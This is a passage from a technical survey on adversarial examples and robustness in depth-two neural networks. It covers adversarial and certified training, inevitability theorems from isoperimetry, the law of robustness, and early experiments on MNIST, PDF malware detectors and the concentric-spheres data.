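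For a linear classifier w·x + b, the inner problem can be solved exactly, and the worst perturbation lowers the label times the output by ε‖w‖. With a hidden layer, finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard in general. PGD may miss it, in which case training minimises a loss lower than the true worst-case loss. Yin and Lesage-Landry (2026) note in *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks* that the usual method solves the min-max problem only approximately and is not guaranteed to converge.

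With ten PGD steps per update, the method also needs about eleven times as many gradient computations as standard training. It can lower accuracy if ε is too large for the data. In the cluster model, perturbations longer than √(d/2) can move examples of opposite classes to the same point, and no network can fit both labels there.

Theory for depth-two networks began with lazy training, where the existing guarantee assumes that a robust lazy network exists. In *Feature Purification* (2020), Allen-Zhu and Li instead analysed ReLU networks that learn features. In their model, each input combines a few of many hidden features, plus noise, and a linear rule on the features' coefficients determines the label. They proved that ordinary training from random weights gives an accurate network that is not robust to small perturbations. Adversarial training then makes it robust to every perturbation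 of the same size, even if the attack used in training takes only one gradient step.

Allen-Zhu and Li trace the fragility to what they call dense mixtures. During ordinary training, each neuron learns a useful feature but also picks up small amounts of many others. Suppose a neuron has weight 1 on its main feature and weights of +0.01 or −0.01 on 10,000 others, and all the features are perpendicular and have length 1. An ordinary input that contains 25 of the others changes the neuron's input by only about 0.05, because the signs mostly cancel. A perturbation of length 1 along the whole mixture changes it by 0.01 × √10,000 = 1, as much as the main feature does. Removing the mixture therefore barely lowers accuracy and takes away the attacker's best direction. They call this removal feature purification.

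They also proved that linear classifiers, low-degree polynomials and the network's own neural tangent model can't achieve the same robustness, however they are trained. Robustness in their setting therefore requires feature learning, which is consistent with the negative results on lazy training. The success of the one-step attack is harder to generalise, because networks trained with it in practice have often failed against PGD. The theorem seems to rely on the simple structure of its data.

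According to Yin and Lesage-Landry, Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi (2023) later avoided the uncertain convergence by replacing the min-max problem for depth-two networks with a convex one, which standard methods can solve to its global optimum. The convex problem is a surrogate, so its best solution may not be the best solution to the original problem.

### Training with a certificate

PGD gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Training can instead minimize an upper bound, so that a low value proves robustness. An early example is *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018), which does this for networks with one hidden layer.

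Raghunathan and colleagues limited the change to each input coordinate to ε. The output can then change by at most ε times the largest possible sum of the absolute values of the gradient's coordinates. Finding this largest sum means choosing a state, on or off, for every neuron and a sign for every input coordinate, which is a hard combinatorial problem. They replaced it with a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem whose unknown is a matrix. In effect, the program replaces each choice with a vector of length 1, and products of choices with inner products of vectors. It still allows every original choice, along with other solutions, so its maximum can't be smaller than the true one, and the certificate is valid.

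The small network from the section on search methods shows how loose such a bound can be. Its output is 4σ(x₁) + 4σ(x₂) − σ(x₂ + 3). With all three neurons on, the gradient is (4, 3), whose entries sum to 7, the largest sum at any input. The semidefinite program gives 8 because it also allows neuron 2 to be on while neuron 3 is off, which no input can cause. At the input (1, 1), where the output is 4, the bound of 8 certifies changes of up to 4/8 = 0.5 per coordinate, while the true limit is 4/7, or about 0.57.

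Because the bound varies smoothly enough with the weights, Raghunathan and colleagues could add it to the training loss and lower both together. On MNIST, with pixel values between 0 and 1, they obtained a network and a proof that no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1 could push the test error above 35 per cent. The proof covers attacks not yet invented, which testing with PGD cannot do. But it gives no guarantee for up to 35 per cent of the test images, and the true worst-case error may be anywhere below that. The semidefinite program also takes a lot of computation, because its matrix has a row for each input coordinate and each neuron, plus one more, which makes 1,285 rows for 784 pixels and 500 neurons.

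### Convex training with a Lipschitz penalty

Yin and Lesage-Landry penalise an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant L, which gives a certificate for Euclidean perturbations. The bound comes from another semidefinite program, published by Fazlyab and colleagues in 2019. For the small network, the bound is √32, or about 5.7, while the true L is 5 and the sum of |aᵢ|‖wᵢ‖ is 9. The bound is slightly larger than L because, as before, the program allows the impossible combination of neurons 2 and 3.

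Earlier work trained networks with this penalty using an algorithm that was not guaranteed to converge, because the training problem has many local optima. Yin and Lesage-Landry start from a trained network and fix its output weights and the on/off state of every neuron on every training input. Each neuron's output on a training input is then either zero or a linear function of the neuron's weights, so the squared error becomes convex. They also fix some auxiliary numbers in the semidefinite program, which makes the whole problem convex.

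A solver can now find the best network that keeps these on/off states. The starting network is one of the candidates, so the error plus the penalty is no higher than before. The method then updates the auxiliary numbers and repeats. This sum never increases from one round to the next, but the method isn't guaranteed to find the best network overall, because a different set of on/off states might do better. The number of possible sets grows exponentially with the rank of the data, so trying them all is impractical.

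Yin and Lesage-Landry tested networks with 100 hidden neurons on regression tasks, where the output is a number and an attack tries to increase the error. They did not test classification. The new method lowered the training objective by 4 to 7 per cent on average compared with the earlier algorithm, depending on the data set. Keeping only a random half of the neurons' on/off patterns raised the objective on every data set and more than doubled it on two. On the test data, the method had the lowest median error across unperturbed inputs and two sizes of PGD attack for only some combinations of data set and starting network. Yin and Lesage-Landry note the usual trade-off between error on unperturbed inputs and error under attack.

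A penalty on L can also favour a fragile network over a robust one. Of the two toy networks from the first section, the robust one with biases has L = 2, while the fragile one without biases has L = 1.

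## Limits that hold whatever the training method

A better activation, loss or set of labels can lead training to a robust network only if one exists. Some theorems show that no classifier can be robust on certain data, or that no network of a certain size can be robust, so no training method can produce a robust network in those cases.

### Most of a sphere is close to any boundary

Suppose the inputs lie on a high-dimensional unit sphere, and a classifier assigns at most half of the sphere to one class. In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues prove that almost all inputs from that class are misclassified or close to the decision boundary, unless the class is concentrated in a tiny part of the sphere.

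The simplest boundary is an equator that cuts the sphere into two halves. A point's distance from the equator depends on only one of its coordinates. The squares of the d coordinates add up to 1, so a coordinate's typical size is 1/√d, or about 0.032 for d = 1,001. Points more than 0.1 from the equator are rare, because that one coordinate would have to be more than three times its typical size.

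No other boundary does better. By the isoperimetric inequality for the sphere, of all regions that cover at least half of it, a half-sphere has the fewest points within any given distance ε. The region outside the class covers at least half of the sphere. The share of the sphere more than ε away from that region is therefore no larger than it would be for a half-sphere, where it is at most

√(π/8) · exp(−(d − 1)ε²/2).

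If the density of a class's inputs is nowhere more than V times that of a uniform distribution over the sphere, then at most V times this share of them are both correctly classified and more than ε away from any input that is classified differently.

For d = 1,001 and ε = 0.1, the exponent is −1,000 × 0.01/2 = −5, and the bound is 0.627 × 0.0067 = 0.0042. A class spread evenly over half the sphere has V = 2, so at least 99.2 per cent of its inputs are misclassified or within 0.1 of an input that is classified differently. If inputs are rescaled to length √d, the distance of 0.1 becomes 3.2. With ten times as many dimensions and the same ε, the bound drops to about 10⁻²².

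The distance here is measured along the sphere's surface. The straight-line distance is slightly shorter, so the guarantee covers that too. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) summarises similar theorems for any division of a ball or cube into a small number of sizeable parts.

### A changed answer is not always an error

The theorem counts every nearby input that the classifier labels differently, even when the true label also differs. Suppose the true classes are the two halves of the sphere. A perfect classifier has its boundary at the equator, and nearly all inputs are within 0.1 of it. Moving an input across the equator changes its true label too, so the result is not an adversarial example in the usual sense.

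*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* therefore distinguishes this definition from a second one, which requires the classifier to be wrong at the nearby input. Concentration matters under the second definition too, because most of the sphere is close to even a small set of errors. Suppose a classifier gets 1 per cent of the sphere wrong, again with d = 1,001. The errors are hardest to reach if they form a single cap, where one coordinate exceeds 0.074, or 2.33 times its typical size. Half of the sphere is then within 0.074 of an error, and 99 per cent is within 0.15. To keep even half of the inputs more than 0.3 away from every error, the classifier would need an error rate below about 10⁻²⁰.

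In the concentric-spheres data of Gilmer and colleagues (2018), each class lies on its own sphere, so a nearby error on the same sphere is an adversarial example in the full sense. Every classifier with a realistic error rate has adversarial examples on data spread this evenly, so they are inevitable there in the strongest of the three senses.

### Real data fill very little of the space

An image whose pixels range from 0 to 1 lies in a cube, for which Shafahi and colleagues prove a similar bound. If a classifier assigns at most half of the cube to a class, the share of that class's inputs that are safe within Euclidean distance ε is at most

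U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε),

where U is the highest density of the class relative to an even spread. With U = 1 and ε = 1, this is 0.0003, however many pixels there are. An evenly random image of 784 pixels has length about 16, so a perturbation of length 1 is fairly small, and it gets relatively smaller as the number of pixels grows.

But U = 1 means that every pixel is independent random noise. Suppose instead that the images of a class are random but every pixel stays in the darker half of its range. Restricting each pixel this way doubles the density, so U is 2⁷⁸⁴, about 10²³⁶. The bound then gives no information until ε reaches about 9.3, which is more than the length of a typical image in this class (about 8). Real photographs are far more restricted than these dark random images, since neighbouring pixels are usually similar.

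If images lie exactly on a low-dimensional surface, U is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues reply that adding a little random noise to every pixel thickens the surface and makes U finite. They say the argument is still relevant "at least in theory", but U can remain enormous. For example, adding noise of up to 0.05 in either direction to each pixel of a single 784-pixel image gives a density of 10⁷⁸⁴, which makes the bound uninformative for any ε below about 17.

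Their second answer is a thought experiment showing that higher dimension alone does not lower the limit on robustness. They enlarge every MNIST image by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. This multiplies the Euclidean length of the image by b, and does the same to any perturbation enlarged in the same way. A classifier for the large images can average each block and then apply a classifier for the small ones. Averaging shortens any perturbation by at least a factor of b, so this classifier is no easier to fool than the one for small images, relative to the length of the images. As b grows, U grows just fast enough to cancel the effect of the extra dimensions.

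In experiments by Shafahi and colleagues, ordinary training produced classifiers that were much easier to fool on enlarged images. Since the limit had not changed, the added fragility came from training. After adversarial training, the perturbations needed to fool the classifiers doubled each time the image width doubled, as the theorem predicts for the best possible classifier. The researchers suspect that these classifiers were near the limit. The doubling is weak evidence for this, because any training method that treats an enlarged image like the original would produce it, even if its classifiers were far from the limit.

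Shafahi and colleagues also compared MNIST images enlarged to 3,136 pixels with CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 coordinates. Both data sets have ten classes, but the CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They attribute part of the difference to the greater variety of the CIFAR-10 images, which lowers U and therefore the limit on robustness. Nobody has measured U for either data set, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

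The limits also depend on how perturbations are measured. A classifier that checks only whether one particular pixel is above ½ splits the cube in half. If an attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.03, only the 6 per cent of evenly spread images with that pixel between 0.47 and 0.53 are vulnerable. So no general theorem can guarantee adversarial examples for most evenly spread images under such a tight per-pixel limit. If the attacker may instead change a few pixels by any amount, a third bound shows that changing 65 of 784 pixels is enough to create adversarial examples for 99 per cent of the images when U = 1.

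### Images from a generator

According to Shafahi and colleagues, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) instead assumed that a generative model turns random Gaussian vectors into images. The images can then lie on a thin, curved surface, because the concentration argument can use the Gaussian vectors rather than the pixels.

Suppose a classifier divides the generated images into two equally likely groups. The isoperimetric inequality for Gaussian vectors implies that at least 95 per cent of the generator's input vectors are within distance 2 of a vector whose image falls in the other group. If the generator stretches distances by a factor of at most G, the two images are at most 2G apart. When a typical image has a norm much larger than 2G, nearly every image therefore has a relatively small perturbation that changes its classification, and the generator could have produced the perturbed image.

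This theorem's relevance depends on whether such a generator describes real data. A continuous generator can change any image it produces gradually into any other, so it also produces images that lie between the classes. It therefore cannot produce data with a gap between the classes, such as tight clusters. The robust networks constructed for clustered data are consistent with the theorem because those data violate its assumption.

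### Why few neurons force a steep slope

The second kind of limit depends on the size of the network. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj conjectured, as described in the first section, that the Lipschitz constant L is at least of order √(n/m) for random labels and inputs of length 1. They proved this when n is about as large as d, and when the activation is a polynomial of degree p, n is about dᵖ and the network has about dᵖ⁻¹ neurons. For networks without biases, they also proved that a common upper bound on L, which ignores which neurons are active, is at least √(n/m).

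Bubeck and Sellke soon proved a much more general law in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021), using an argument that counts functions. Under this law, fitting noisy data smoothly takes about d times as many parameters as merely fitting them, where d is the dimension of the data.

1. On a high-dimensional sphere, a function with Lipschitz constant L is nearly constant. Its outputs at random inputs typically differ from their average by no more than order L/√d. With d = 10,000 and L = 10, that is about 0.1, but the labels are +1 and −1.
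2. One fixed function of this kind is therefore very unlikely to fit n random labels. The probability is at most about exp(−c·nd/L²), where c is a constant.
3. A network with p parameters of limited size can produce only about exp(p · log) noticeably different functions, where "log" stands for a logarithmic factor. For one of them to fit the labels, p · log must be at least of order nd/L².

Solving for L gives a lower bound of order √(nd/p), up to the logarithmic factor. A depth-two network has about md parameters, so the bound becomes √(n/m).

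The count in step 3 fails if the weights can be arbitrarily large, because the network can then produce infinitely many functions that differ noticeably. Bubeck and Sellke therefore required the weights to grow no faster than a power of the problem's size. They showed by counterexample that some such condition is necessary for networks with two hidden layers. The original conjecture allows weights of any size, so their theorem did not settle it.

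### Arbitrary weights

*A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, a preprint by Yitzchak Shmalo dated 7 July 2026, claims to remove the condition for depth-two ReLU networks. It counts the functions a network can compute instead of the weights that produce them.

The slope of a ReLU network jumps by |aᵢ|‖wᵢ‖ where neuron i switches on. Once neurons that switch on the same surface are merged, most points on each neuron's surface lie on no other neuron's surface, so nothing can cancel the jump there. Every slope of f lies between −L and L, so no jump can exceed 2L. A small L therefore limits every |aᵢ|‖wᵢ‖ in the merged network, even if the original weights were huge.

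For example, the terms 1,000,000σ(x₁) and −1,000,000σ(x₁) cancel, and merging removes them. If the second term is −1,000,000σ(x₁ − 0.001), the two add up to a constant for x₁ above 0.001, but the slope between 0 and 0.001 is a million. Large weights that do not cancel exactly therefore create a steep slope somewhere. Once the weights are bounded, the counting argument holds again.

For random labels, the resulting bound on L is of order

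√(n / (m · log(mnd))),

up to constants inside and outside the logarithm. It covers inputs spread evenly over a sphere in at least three dimensions, as well as Gaussian inputs, and it applies even if the network fits the labels only somewhat better than chance. The table compares it with the conjecture for a million examples in 10,000 dimensions, with all unspecified constants set to 1.

| Neurons m | Examples per neuron | Conjectured bound on L | Bound with the logarithm |
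|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 100 | 19 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 1.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.16 |

Any function that fits the labels has a Lipschitz constant L of at least about 1.4, because its output changes by 2 between inputs that are about 1.4 apart. With these constants, the new bound improves on this minimum only when there are more than about 60 examples per neuron.

The proof doesn't extend to smooth activations, because when σ is smooth and η is tiny, the expression (σ(t + η) − σ(t))/η has enormous coefficients but can still have a moderate slope. For a single neuron, the preprint proves the conjecture for every Lipschitz activation and without the logarithm. For wider networks with general activations, it has results only in some ranges of width and dimension. It is also unknown whether the logarithm is necessary for ReLU networks.

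The step about slopes is short and easy to verify for inputs that fill a ball, but no independent check of the complete proof appears to have been published. Shmalo is the only author, and he used generative AI tools in drafting and revision. Until such a check is published, the law for arbitrary weights is credible but not yet established as a theorem.

Shmalo also trained networks on 192 random examples in 24 dimensions, with a penalty meant to keep slopes low. Widening the networks from 24 to 384 neurons reduced the steepest slope he found only from 5.5 to 4.8, while √(n/m) fell from 2.8 to 0.7. The penalty acts on an overestimate of L, and the training did not reach the best possible network, so flatter networks may exist. Still, a lower bound of this kind can be far below the slopes that training produces.

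### From a steep slope to an adversarial example

A large L does not prove that any particular input has an adversarial example, as the toy network with biases showed. That network's slope is steepest only at inputs much longer than the training inputs, but a slope can also be steep and harmless on the sphere itself. For example, we can add the neuron 1,000σ(v·x − 0.9), where v is a random direction of length 1, to a network that is robust on a million random inputs of length 1 in 10,000 dimensions. The largest v·x among these inputs is about 0.05. The new neuron therefore stays off at all the inputs and under every perturbation shorter than 0.85, so the network withstands these perturbations as well as before. On the part of the sphere where the neuron is on, it can create a slope of more than 400.

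A different argument shows that very narrow networks have adversarial examples. The output depends on x only through the m numbers wᵢ·x, and these are determined by the part of x in the subspace spanned by the weight vectors, which has at most m dimensions. An attacker can replace this part with that of an input from the other class and leave the rest of x unchanged. The network then gives exactly the same output as it does for the other input.

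With 10,000 dimensions and inputs of length 100, two random inputs are about 141 apart. Their projections onto a random 100-dimensional subspace are about 14 apart, because projection multiplies the distance by about √(100/10,000), or 0.1. Training can produce a better subspace, but with a million examples no subspace raises the root-mean-square distance above about 16. If 100 neurons could fit such data, an attacker could flip the output on a typical input with a perturbation about a sixth as long as the input, whatever the weights. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj used the same projection to prove their conjecture for n close to d.

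When inputs are spread evenly in all directions, networks with far fewer hidden neurons than input dimensions are inevitably vulnerable to adversarial examples. Networks this narrow can avoid the problem on clustered data, because the weight vectors of a few neurons can point along the cluster centres and preserve the distances between them.

Wider networks can avoid it too. In another construction by Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj, each neuron fits a group of examples with the same label and is off at all the others. If each neuron fits ten of the million random examples, the network has 100,000 neurons, and each weight vector has length about 3.2 when the inputs have length 1. By a direct calculation, no neuron then turns on or off within about 0.08 of any training input, which is 8 on the scale where inputs have length 100. The network therefore resists perturbations up to about that size.

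The law of robustness thus does not make adversarial examples inevitable at every width below n. It limits what a Lipschitz certificate can guarantee.

### Data designed to defeat a fixed size

Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021), in *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, proved a limit for networks whose number of neurons is fixed before the amount of data is known. The theorem covers ReLU networks with one or more hidden layers. For certain data, some network of that size fits all training and test examples perfectly, but every network of that size, whatever its weights, is wrong at or extremely close to some of these examples. Some larger network is both accurate and stable on the same data.

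A toy version with two input coordinates shows how this can happen. The range of x₁ from 0 to 1 consists of 1,000 equal stripes whose true labels alternate between +1 and −1. The true label does not depend on x₂. Each input lies in the middle of a stripe and has x₂ = 0.000001 if its label is +1 and 0 if it is −1.

Two neurons are enough to classify all these inputs correctly:

f(x) = σ(2,000,000x₂) − σ(1).

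The network predicts the label from x₂, so lowering x₂ by 0.000001 flips its output from +1 to −1 at every positive input without changing the true label. Bastounis and colleagues identify the same cause in their proof, where the successful network relies on a feature that predicts the label well but is itself unstable.

A stable network has to follow the stripes. Along the line x₂ = 0, a network with m neurons has at most m + 1 straight pieces, and each piece changes sign at most once. With 100 neurons, the output can change sign at most 101 times, while the true label changes 999 times, so the network gives the wrong answer in at least 449 of the 1,000 stripes on this line. Whatever the training method, each of these mistakes is at an input or within 0.000001 of one. About 1,000 neurons can follow all the stripes and withstand perturbations up to 0.0005. If there are infinitely many, ever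 narrower stripes, a network of any fixed width will fail once there are enough examples.

The perturbations in the theorem can be shorter than any ε chosen in advance, but the data then depend on ε. Each perturbation changes at most two coordinates, and the same perturbation works on at least q examples. For a depth-two network with m neurons, the training and test sets together must have at least on the order of (q(m + 1))^(3/2) examples. With 100 neurons, a million examples and the unspecified constant set to 1, q is 99, or about 0.01 per cent of the examples. Bastounis and colleagues call the networks "universally unstable", but the theorem guarantees instability at only a small share of the data, and that share shrinks as the dataset grows.

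The stable network is also guaranteed to withstand only very small input changes, of up to (CN/p)⁻⁴ in each coordinate, where N is the size of the larger of the two sets, p is the allowed probability of failure and C is a constant. For N = 1,000, p = 0.1 and C = 1, that is 10⁻¹⁶, about the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic. The theorem therefore proves that a stable network exists, but not that it would withstand a practical attack.

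Bastounis and colleagues conclude that standard deep learning methods do not find the stable networks that exist. More precisely, methods that fix the network's size before seeing the data cannot find them because no network of that size is stable. This limit comes from the networks' capacity, so it would hold even for a perfect training method. Adversarial training cannot help in this setting because it searches among the same networks. The theorem does not apply when the size is chosen after seeing the data. It also does not apply to networks with as many neurons as examples, because the number of examples it requires grows faster than the width.

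### Why random noise seldom finds the weakness

Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, distinguishes between whether a nearby failure exists and whether a particular method can reach it. Random noise, for example, rarely reaches one in high dimension.

As in the linear example from the first section, suppose the boundary is flat and at a distance of 1 from an input with 10,000 coordinates. A random perturbation of length r typically moves the input only r/100 towards or away from the boundary.

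| Length of the random perturbation | Chance of crossing the boundary |
|---|---|
| 1 | practically zero |
| 10 | about 10⁻²³ |
| 20 | 0.00003% |
| 50 | 2.3% |
| 100 | 16% |

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that linear classifiers are more robust to random noise than to chosen perturbations by a factor of order √d, where d is the input dimension. Here √d is 100, and a million trials of random noise ten times as long as the adversarial perturbation would almost certainly find none that changes the classification.

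*How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) reports the same contrast in practical image networks, where small attacks easily caused errors that even large random noise did not. It calls such a classifier probabilistically stable but deterministically unstable. The contrast requires high dimension. In the striped example, which has only two coordinates, a random perturbation of length 0.000001 flips the two-neuron network's output at a positive input about a third of the time.

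Noise tests are still informative when the noise is long enough to cause some failures. If noise of length 50 flips the output in 2.3 per cent of trials and the boundary is roughly flat, one can infer from the table that the boundary is only about 1 away. If shorter noise causes no failures, the test gives no such estimate, and an adversarial example may be just as close.

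## Experiments on trained shallow networks

Researchers were fooling shallow classifiers in experiments years before theorists proved anything about such attacks. Early studies trained a classifier, attacked it and recorded how often the attack succeeded. Later studies looked for the cause by changing one factor, such as the number of training examples, and measuring robustness again.

### The first attacks

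In their 2013 experiments on malicious PDF files, Biggio and colleagues gave each detector about 100 input features, each counting how often a particular keyword occurred in the file's structure. Objects are easy to add to a PDF file but hard to remove without breaking it, so the attack could only raise the counts. The altered file still contains its malicious code, so its true label is guaranteed to stay the same. Researchers usually have to assume this in image experiments.

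Each detector was set to raise a false alarm on 0.5 per cent of harmless files. Adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear support vector machine, which is trained to separate the classes by a large margin. The gradient of a linear function is the same everywhere, so the attack kept adding the keyword with the most favourable weight until its count reached the maximum, then moved to the next.

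Depth-two networks seemed much harder to evade because the search often failed. Their neurons and output used the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. Its slope at an output of g is g(1 − g), which is only 0.0001 when g = 0.9999. For most malicious files, the output hardly changed and the search stopped after a few steps. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the counts towards those of harmless files, the attack succeeded far more often.

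Biggio and colleagues also attacked the detector without access to its weights. They trained a copy on 100 files labelled by the original detector, and attacks designed on the copy evaded the original almost as often as attacks designed using its weights.

Szegedy and colleagues measured how much they had to change MNIST digits before a classifier got every training image wrong. They reported the root-mean-square change per pixel. The table lists Euclidean lengths, which are their figures multiplied by √784 = 28. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a typical digit has length about 9.

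| Classifier | Test error | Average perturbation length |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak weight decay | 7.4% | 1.7 |
| Linear, very strong weight decay | 20% | 3.9 |
| One hidden layer, 400 neurons | 1.9% | 2.4 |
| Two hidden layers, 100 neurons each | 1.6% | 1.6 |
| Two hidden layers, 200 neurons each | 1.5% | 1.8 |

Fooling the network with one hidden layer took a perturbation with about a quarter of the image's norm, so it was far less fragile than the deep image classifiers that a change of 0.2 per cent can fool. Its hidden layer came from an autoencoder and stayed fixed while the output weights were trained to classify digits, so the theorems about networks whose hidden layer is trained don't apply to it.

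Adversarial examples transferred between these classifiers, but only weakly when the perturbations were shortest. Images that fooled the one-hidden-layer network produced error rates of 9.4 and 6.6 per cent in the two deeper ones, while slightly longer random noise caused no errors. Szegedy and colleagues also trained two networks with the same two-hidden-layer design on separate halves of the data. Perturbations made for the first network produced an error rate of 5.9 per cent in the second. Lengthening them from about 1.7 to 2.8 raised the error rate to 43 per cent, compared with 2.7 per cent for noise of the same length. A perturbation that only just crosses one network's decision boundary may not reach another's, so a transfer rate is hard to interpret without the length of the perturbations.

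### Near-linear behaviour as an explanation

The linear classifier with weak weight decay was about as easy to fool as the networks with two hidden layers, which suggests that complicated non-linear behaviour is not what makes networks fragile. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are fragile because they are too linear. ReLU networks are piecewise linear, and practitioners tune sigmoid networks to stay mostly in the range where the sigmoid is nearly linear, which makes them easier to train.

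The main evidence in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" was the success of the fast gradient sign method, which treats the network as linear. With ε = 0.25, the method raised the error of a linear ten-digit classifier to 99.9 per cent. The error of a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s rose from 1.6 to 99 per cent. A maxout network, a deeper network whose neurons output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered digits.

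A change of 0.25 in every pixel has a Euclidean length of 7, which is most of the length of a digit. Goodfellow and colleagues justified this size by noting that MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white and that people can still read the altered digits. The experiment shows that one step in a fixed direction can mislead a network, but the step is too long to show how close the boundary is.

The hypothesis also implies that less linear models should resist adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a shallow radial-basis-function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only to inputs near stored centres. It still misclassified 55.4 per cent of the altered digits, but its average confidence in these mistakes was 1.2 per cent, compared with 60.6 per cent on unaltered digits. The network was therefore resistant only in the sense that its low confidence indicated uncertainty. The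 comparison doesn't isolate the effect of linearity, because an RBF network also differs from a linear classifier in capacity and in how it generalises.

If networks all resemble the linear classifier for the same data, they should make the same mistakes. When the linear classifier and the maxout network both misclassified an altered digit, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6 per cent of the time. For the RBF network and the maxout network, the figure was 54.3 per cent. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that linear behaviour causes a large part, but not all, of the transfer of adversarial examples between models. They also ruled out the idea that adversarial examples are quirks of individual networks, because averaging twelve maxout networks still gave an error of 91.1 per cent.

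The theorems on clustered data partly support the hypothesis. The fragile networks in those theorems add up many small changes, much as a linear classifier does, while the robust ones suppress them. Goodfellow and colleagues tried quadratic neurons in 2014, but every model that resisted attack also fitted the training data poorly. Min and Vidal later trained polynomial ReLU networks that were both accurate and more robust. But near-linearity can't be necessary for adversarial examples, because a purely quadratic network can have them too.

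### Two spheres and a network with computable errors

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer and colleagues studied such a network on data whose true labels are known everywhere. The inputs have d = 500 coordinates and lie on one of two spheres around the origin, with radius 1 or 1.3. The task is to tell which. The network has one hidden layer of m = 1,000 neurons without biases, and squares each neuron's input:

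f(x) = c · Σᵢ (wᵢ·x)² + b,

where c is positive, b is negative, and a positive output means the outer sphere. Rotating the coordinate axes and dividing by −b leaves every decision unchanged and gives

α₁z₁² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² − 1,

where z is the rotated input. The decision boundary is therefore an ellipsoid. If some αᵢ is greater than 1, the inner point that lies entirely along that axis gets a positive output, which is wrong. If some αᵢ is less than 1/1.3², or about 0.59, the outer point along that axis gets a negative output. The network makes no errors exactly when all 500 coefficients lie between 0.59 and 1.

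A network can have every coefficient wrong and still make almost no errors. Suppose 250 coefficients are 1.2 and the other 250 are 0.4. Let F be the share of an inner point's squared length that falls on the first 250 axes. The output is 0.4 + 0.8F − 1, which is positive, and therefore an error, only if F exceeds 0.75. For a random point, F is a ratio of sums over many coordinates, so it stays close to 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.03. An exact calculation gives an error rate of about 10⁻¹⁷ on the inner sphere.

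Yet nearly every inner point is close to an error. F is the squared sine of the angle between the point and the subspace of the last 250 axes, so the angle is 45° when F = 0.5 and 60° when F = 0.75. Rotating the point by 15° is therefore enough to reach an error. This rotation moves the point only 0.26, while two random inner points are about 1.41 apart. The rotated point is still on the inner sphere, so its true label is unchanged.

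Gilmer and colleagues found the same pattern after training. When every training step used fresh examples, 50 million in all, training ended with all 500 coefficients in the correct range and no adversarial examples. When they limited the training set to a million examples, the network made no errors on 20 million random test points, but most of its coefficients were wrong. (They report 325 wrong coefficients in one place and 394 in another, with estimated error rates of 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹¹.)

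Both runs used the same network and data distribution, so the difference comes from the number of training examples. The geometry of the sphere makes adversarial examples inevitable only for classifiers that make some errors, and here ordinary training produced one that makes none. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) instead uses a feature that robustly separates the two spheres, and gets a classifier that is near-perfect under attack on the same kind of data.

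The training objective also matters. In another run, Gilmer and colleagues started the network with all its coefficients correct. Further training lowered the average loss, but after 1,000 steps adversarial examples had appeared. The average loss falls as outputs at typical points grow larger, and this can happen while a few coefficients drift out of the correct range. Training can therefore make a perfect classifier worse, as it can with the two-neuron network whose boundary starts in the best position.

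Width also limits accuracy. If a network has fewer neurons than input coordinates, some direction is perpendicular to every weight vector, so at least one coefficient is zero and the network must misclassify some outer points. A network with 1,000 neurons and 2,000 input coordinates had estimated error rates of 10⁻²¹ on the inner sphere and 10⁻⁹ on the outer one, too low for ordinary testing to show that the network was too narrow for the task.

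### How far error rates explain fragility

Gilmer and colleagues also trained 60 networks of three designs, including ReLU networks with two and eight hidden layers, on training sets of different sizes. The average distance to the nearest error was always close to the greatest distance that any classifier with the same error rate could achieve. They concluded that a network can become much more robust on these data only by making fewer errors.

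This comparison leaves out the most accurate networks, because a million random test points are too few to measure their error rates. Another result suggests that such networks may be further from the optimum. A ReLU network with two hidden layers made no errors on ten million points on the inner sphere, but an attack confined to that sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18. A network with the same average distance could misclassify about 3 in 100,000 points, or about 300 of the ten million, if its errors were arranged as favourably as possible. The trained network misclassified none of them, so it was more fragile than its error rate required.

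A distance of 0.18 is also not very small for this task. The spheres are 0.3 apart, so the perturbation is more than half as long as the shortest one that would truly change the class.

The explanation works less well on MNIST. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error set that covers 1 per cent of the digits and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from a digit. For an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7 per cent, the average distance to an error was only 1.3. A network with that error rate could be several times more robust, so something else must account for the gap.

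### Packing features into too few hidden units

One candidate is that networks store more features than they have hidden units, a practice known as superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied it by training small networks to compress d numbers into m hidden units and then restore them:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Each input coordinate is one feature, and column i of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature i in the hidden layer. The hidden layer is linear and the ReLU is applied only at the output, so this is not quite the depth-two network of the theorems. There are also no classes, so an attack tries to increase the reconstruction error.

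Each feature is zero with some probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. If most features are usually active, the network stores the m most important ones and drops the rest. If features are rarely active, it stores more than m of them along directions that are not perpendicular, so an active feature slightly changes the restored values of the others. This interference does little harm because few features are active at once and negative biases remove small disturbances.

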